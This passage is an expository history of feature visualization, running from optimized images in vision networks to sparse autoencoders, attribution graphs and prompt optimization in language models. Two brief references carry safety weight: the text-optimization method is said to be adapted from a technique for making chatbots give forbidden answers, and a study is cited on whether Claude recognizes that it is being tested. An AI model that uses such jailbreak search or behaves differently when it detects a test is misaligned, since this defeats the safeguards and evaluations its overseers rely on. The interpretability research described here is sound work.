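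The real scores were near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the layers with scores near 0, an optimized image of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as a photograph of an aeroplane does. Some difference is harmless, because an optimized image has no natural background and need not share a photograph's colours or fine textures. But the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where a good image of a cat ought to activate the same neurons as a photograph of one. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the images do not explain how the network processes photographs. They tested only images for the final categories, so the result may not apply to images of single channels in the middle of the network, such as the curve detectors.

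In the third, mathematical part of their work, Geirhos and colleagues supposed that a perfect optimizer had found the images that activate a neuron most and least. They asked how well someone could use these two images and their activations to predict the neuron's activation for any other image. If activations range from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. They proved that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any neuron, there is another possible neuron with the same two extreme images for which the rule is off by at least 0.5 on some input. The result holds even if the function is known to be a neural network, and it also holds for the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees require strong assumptions, such as that the activation changes very slowly as the image changes.

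The theorem concerns the worst case. It rules out a guarantee that the images are reliable, so an optimized image is not sufficient proof of what a neuron does. It does not imply that the images usually mislead, and the 82% in the first human experiment shows that images from trained networks are more reliable than in the worst case.

### The case for keeping them

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert never offered the images as proof. They wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they showed dataset examples alongside their optimized images. The Circuits work gave seven arguments that a neuron detects curves. One used optimized images, while others used drawn stimuli and a reading of the weights.

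That defence is fair, but experiments have only partly tested it. The mixed condition in the 2021 experiment combined optimized images with photographs, much as the Distill articles do, and people did no better than with either kind alone. Participants in these experiments could not look at weights or try out their own drawings, which were the stronger checks in the Circuits work. Relying on photographs instead is also risky because, as Geirhos and colleagues pointed out, an adversary can manipulate which dataset examples a neuron prefers.

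They advised using the images to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other methods. The best results of the earlier work had already used the images this way. For example, an atlas suggested that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make the network label it a shark, and an experiment then confirmed this. An image used for such guesses needs to be suggestive and easy to make, and a wrong guess leads only to a failed experiment.

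### Changing the constraints

Researchers have meanwhile tried to make better images. Fel and colleagues found that on a vision transformer the 2017 method produces far more fine detail than natural images contain. Their method, MACO, also describes the image as a sum of waves, but separates the strength of each wave (its magnitude, $r$) from the position of its crests (its phase, $\varphi$):

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})$$

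Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up into an image. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases. The program can still move edges but can no longer raise the activation by strengthening fine noise.

Fel and colleagues gave a version of the hidden-patch test to 174 people, using the output neurons of three networks. Participants chose correctly more often with MACO's images than with those of the 2017 method. Their accuracy with the 2017 method's images did not differ significantly from their accuracy with no images. Fel and colleagues warned that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations. If a network relies on something with an unnatural spectrum, an image with a natural spectrum may not show it.

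Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, went further and gave up maximizing the activation. A channel objective rewards an eye at every position, so eyes tend to fill the picture. VITAL instead aims for the mixture of strong and weak activations that real images produce. It works as follows:

1. Collect reference images. For a category, these are random photographs of it; for a neuron inside the network, they are the pieces of photographs that activate it most.
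2. At a few layers, record each channel's activations at all positions, sort them by size, and average the sorted lists over the reference images.
3. Rank the same channel's activations in the image under construction, and give each position the reference value of the same rank as its target.
4. Change the image to reduce the average squared difference between activations and targets, with small penalties for noise and extreme pixel values.

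Suppose a channel has four positions and the sorted reference values are 0, 0, 1 and 5, as they might be for a photograph with one eye. The image under construction has activations of 4, 2, 3 and 5. Matching these to the reference values by rank gives targets of 1, 0, 0 and 5, so the loss is (9 + 4 + 9 + 0) / 4 = 5.5. Maximization would strengthen all four responses, but reducing this loss keeps the strong response at the last position and weakens the other three, so one eye remains.

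Matching real images brings back the tennis ball problem, because the reference images also contain whatever usually appears with the feature. For neurons inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target neuron. Grass behind an animal may strongly activate a channel, but if that activation contributes nothing to an ear detector, its weight is close to zero.

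Görgün and colleagues tested whether CLIP, which had no part in making the images, could identify the category each was meant to show. For ResNet50, it correctly identified 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 6.7% of those from the 2017 method, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. The researchers also asked 58 people to rate how well images fit a category name, rate how well images for inner neurons match the photographs that activate those neurons, and describe images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks.

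These are large gains in legibility, but they are weaker evidence that the images accurately represent the network. VITAL models its images on photographs like those in the second task, which partly guarantees a good match. VITAL also came first in a further study that used the multiple-choice format of Fel and colleagues. Still, optimization was originally attractive because it did not depend on real photographs. VITAL does depend on them, and it can separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it only as far as its relevance estimates are correct.

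Another approach changes the steps instead of the target. An ordinary gradient passes nothing back through a neuron whose output is zero. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) softens this cut-off when computing the direction of each step, without changing the network. Starting from photographs without ostriches, ten steps towards "ostrich" produced recognizable necks, eyes and beaks, much as DeepDream turned clouds into birds. On three networks, the new steps scored better on average than ordinary gradient ascent on all five main measures of quality, but none of these measures involved people interpreting the pictures.

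In 2026 the discussion turned from single images to whole distributions. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that one extreme image is a poor summary of a feature, and that taking all photographs above some threshold is unstable, because many of them only just pass it. They propose to sample images from

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

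where $p(x)$ is the probability of a natural image, $s(x)$ the feature's activation, $\beta$ the strength of the preference for high activations, and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If 90% of images have an activation of 0 and 10% an activation of 2, then with $\beta = 1$ the second group's weight grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its share rises from 10% to about 45%. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images.

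Zhou and colleagues draw the samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into pictures step by step, and they tested the method on the vision model DINOv3. The pictures stay natural, but the old objection to learned priors applies here too.

### Uses in 2026

The 2017 recipe is still in use. Bladon and Bent applied it to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain scans from the activations of a video network. They optimized each image to raise the predicted activity of one brain region above that of the rest of the cortex. The images showed small edges for early visual areas and larger curves for later ones. Images for a region that responds to motion showed streaks, although every image was still. Those for the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, showed eyes, noses and mouths. The images for a region that responds to places contained only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent declined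 to interpret.

The image with the highest predicted activity in the face area raised it about four times as much as a photograph of a face did (0.339 against 0.080), but the clearest face came from a run with a lower activation. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend choosing images by eye from several runs. This gives better illustrations but weakens the test, because a researcher who expects a face will tend to choose one. Nobody showed the images to a person in a scanner, so the activity values are only the model's predictions.

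In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) used optimized images only to supplement evidence from real cells. They trained a network on more than 100,000 microscope images of nerve cells grown from people with Parkinson's disease and from healthy people, then used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. To interpret a feature, they first mapped where it was active in real cells, then optimized an image for it. The optimized images matched recognizable structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus, though the match was judged by eye.

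## How much of the approach carried over to language models?

*Feature Visualization* (2017) described a problem that later shaped research on language models. The optimized images for one neuron, unit 55 of mixed4e, a layer in the second half of InceptionV1, showed cats, foxes and cars. Mordvintsev and his coauthors took this mix as a hint that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. They considered directions instead, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons. For example, adding a neuron for black and white to one for mosaics gave an image of a black-and-white mosaic. But a layer has infinitely many directions, and they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

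In the first Circuits article, Olah and colleagues returned to unit 55 and called it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, in this case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The optimized images contained whiskers and shiny car fronts rather than a shape common to both. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret, because a weight between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 connections.

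The team also found a case that suggested where polysemantic neurons come from. An earlier layer, mixed4c, has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer instead spreads its car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This lets the network use fewer neurons, and later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. Optimized images had helped expose the problem but could not solve it, because a program can only make an image for a direction that someone has already chosen.

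### Superposition in a toy network

By 2022 Olah was at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be rare in language models, so superposition mattered more there than in InceptionV1. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in tiny networks with invented features. Each network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h = Wx$ and then tries to recover the original:

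$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ a list of constants, and ReLU the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose there are two features but $h$ is a single number. With weights of 1 and −1 and no constants, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the network recovers the first feature as ReLU($h$) and the second as ReLU($-h$):

- If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, then $h$ is 0.8 and the output is (0.8, 0), which is correct.
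- If only the second is active, with a value of 0.5, then $h$ is −0.5 and the output is (0, 0.5), also correct.
- If both are active with these values, $h$ is 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both.

If two features are each active in 5% of inputs, independently, both are active in only 0.25%. Having them share one number therefore causes errors in 0.25% of inputs, while ignoring the second feature would cause errors in 5%. If both features were always active, sharing would cause errors in every input.

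A network trained to store five features in two numbers kept only the two most important when all five were always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in opposite pairs, as in the example. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. It is consistent with InceptionV1 having more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which detect rarer things. Language is also full of rare features, such as the names of little-known people. The earliest mention of superposition that Elhage and colleagues knew of was in work by Arora and others on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. There, the list for a word with several meanings appeared to be a mixture of the lists for each meaning. Researchers might therefore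 have arrived at superposition without studying vision neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

One way to deal with superposition is to train a model without it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic tried this and gave up. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, neurons still had several meanings.

They explained this with an example in which a model has a single neuron, either on or off, and sees four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to the first context, the model predicts the next word correctly there and guesses among three words in the other contexts. Its average loss, the error that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is only ln 2, or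 about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two contexts.

The alternative is to leave the model alone and look for the directions afterwards. Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture had done this on artificial data with a sparse autoencoder, which recovered almost exactly the features they had put in. Bricken and colleagues applied the same kind of tool to a language model. The autoencoder approximates a layer's activations $x$ as

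$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, is the activation of feature $i$. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the activations so as to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes active features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activations exactly with the first two features at 3 and 4, or with the third alone at 5. The penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature.

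The language model was a small transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, with one layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features and mostly studied one with 4,096. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it above 5. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91.

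Studying single neurons would have missed the Arabic script feature. The team looked at the 20 texts that most activated each neuron and found Arabic script in only one text, for one neuron. But they had picked features that were easy to test, and they found no satisfactory overall measure of whether an autoencoder had worked. Adam Jermyn and colleagues later applied the method to a model with eight layers and reported the results in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on language models. They again found interpretable features, but no clear evidence that these were the "true features" or that they had found all of them.

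In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with autoencoders of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, much like the multimodal neurons in CLIP. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge. That year, Gorton returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders and found curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed.

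### Attribution graphs

Features do not by themselves explain how a model arrives at an answer. In InceptionV1, Olah's group had read the weights between neurons. In March 2025 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread presented a counterpart for language models in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one particular output and of how strongly each contributed to the next. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, released an open-source version, which works as follows:

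1. Take a set of transcoders for the model. These are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations.
2. Run the model on one prompt and record which features are active.
3. Hold certain parts of the computation fixed, above all the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the likely next tokens.
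5. Remove the weak connections, then group and label the features that remain.
6. Change some features and run the model again to test the explanation.

Step 3 removes a weakness of the attribution method in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", which relied on slopes staying constant. With the attention pattern and the other nonlinear parts fixed, each feature's input is a sum of earlier contributions, so the calculation is exact. For a prompt that begins "The keys on the cabinet", the graph might show a feature for plural subjects raising the score of the word "are" and a feature for singular nouns lowering it slightly.

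The method holds attention fixed, so the graph can't show why the model attended to one token and not another. The transcoders' predictions are also imperfect. The graph represents the prediction errors as error nodes, which have no interpretation, and if much of the output depends on them, the graph may miss important mechanisms.

An attribution graph also covers only one prompt, whereas the curve circuit in InceptionV1 applies to every image. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the main reason for accepting this limit was to avoid the weights that superposition creates between unrelated features as a side effect. They consider these weights a central obstacle to explaining a model more broadly.

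Labeling is the clearest example of what did not carry over. The Circuits articles used optimized images as names for neurons. To label a feature in an attribution graph, a person reads real texts that strongly activate it, checks which next tokens it makes more likely, and writes a short description. A language model can also write the description, but Hanna and colleagues note that researchers still disagree on how best to evaluate such descriptions.

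### Optimizing text

Optimized inputs are harder to make for language models because text consists of separate tokens. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no token halfway between "dog" and "cat". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, which a program can adjust smoothly, but the adjusted list may not correspond to any token. Replacing it with the nearest real token can sharply reduce the activation, as Bäuerle and Wexler found in 2018 with the language model BERT.

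Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched among real tokens instead. They adapted a method that other researchers had developed to make chatbots produce forbidden answers. It uses the gradient only to suggest which tokens to try. The program starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens. In each round it makes 32 variants of every prompt by replacing one token, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best, for 300 rounds. It scores a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens by

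$$f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1})$$

where $f(t)$ is the activation and $H$ measures how unlikely the language model $m$ considers each token after the ones before it. This second term does the job of regularization in images, since without it the prompts turn into gibberish. The program uses eight values of $\lambda$ at once, because the best value differs between neurons.

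One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example". A nearly meaningless prompt produced an activation of 10.16 and had an average unlikelihood of 8.16, while a readable prompt ending in "so for example" produced an activation of 7.34 and had an average unlikelihood of 3.48. If a prompt's score is its activation minus $\lambda$ times its unlikelihood, the nearly meaningless prompt scores higher at $\lambda = 0.1$ (about 9.3 to 7.0), but the readable one scores higher at $\lambda = 1$ (about 3.9 to 2.0).

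The search found triggers that dataset examples would rarely contain. The neuron also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and combinations such as "i.e. for example" activate it even more strongly than usual. At equal fluency, the optimized text produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens. But in a separate test on random directions in Pythia-12B, searching 100 million tokens of real text did slightly better than optimization once Thompson and colleagues excluded unnatural prompts.

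The search was also unreliable. Across 60 random starts, the highest activation it found for the "example" neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. In Erhan's small image networks, the search had mostly reached the same pattern from every start. Like optimized images, the optimized prompts also showed only what activated the neuron most strongly. They didn't show that below an activation of 5, the neuron responds to many things besides examples.

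Later researchers turned from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders. *ContextBench* (2025), by Graham and colleagues, is a set of tests for such methods. It includes two variants of Thompson's program that use a second model to make the prompts more fluent, similar to the use of learned priors in image work.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found part of the reason for the unreliability. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, token replacements that the gradient ranked highly were hardly more likely than others to raise the activation, although some raised it a great deal. The paper's method therefore begins without gradients, building several separate groups of prompts from tokens the model considers likely. It then improves the prompts with a mixture of gradient-guided and other replacements. It reached a higher activation than the older gradient method on 70.4% of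 the 486 features tested, and a higher activation than Thompson's method on 78.6%.

Three people also rated prompts for 60 features and found ADAPT's significantly easier to interpret than the older gradient method's. Adding a penalty for unnatural text to the older method made no significant difference to the ratings, which is surprising because unconstrained optimization of images gives mostly noise. But the raters, one of whom was an author, could see real examples and a written explanation of each feature. Their ratings therefore measure whether a known pattern was visible in the prompt, not whether someone could have discovered it from the prompt alone.

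Cardoso and colleagues still describe searching a dataset as the standard approach. One reason is that a single pass over a large collection of text provides examples for thousands of features at once, whereas optimization has to start again for each. They report that optimization takes roughly 80 seconds per feature, so one layer's 16,000 features would take about two weeks on a single graphics processor. Optimization makes more sense for a few features of special interest, or for those whose triggers are too rare to turn up in a dataset.

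### A turn towards practical work

Neither sparse autoencoders nor attribution graphs has led to a complete explanation of a large language model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for work it could test against practical safety goals. One of Nanda's examples was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet recognizes that it is being tested. In that study, simple steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction, worked better than complex methods.

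### Credit in the language-model papers

Anthropic's papers cite the Distill work mainly for its findings rather than its technique for making images. Elhage and colleagues cited "Feature Visualization" (2017) as evidence that polysemantic neurons exist and also listed "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" among their references. Their original reference list does not include the DeepDream post, and their acknowledgements, which thank dozens of people, do not mention Mordvintsev. "Towards Monosemanticity" introduces its subject with the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Hanna and colleagues, three of whom were affiliated with Anthropic, also cited "Feature Visualization" for polysemantic neurons.

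The Circuits thread had a more specific influence. Bricken and colleagues took a way of plotting activations from its study of curve detectors and cited the same study for standards of evidence. Elhage and colleagues modelled their invited comments partly on the thread. Other links are only similarities, even where the same people were involved. For instance, "Towards Monosemanticity" maps features with UMAP, the algorithm used for the activation atlases, and Shan Carter was an author of both.

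Researchers who optimize text acknowledge the earlier work on images. Thompson and colleagues cited the DeepDream post and the 2017 article, and called their technique "dreaming" because "feature visualization" seemed the wrong name for something without pictures. Graham and colleagues wrote that feature visualization for vision models inspired *ContextBench*.
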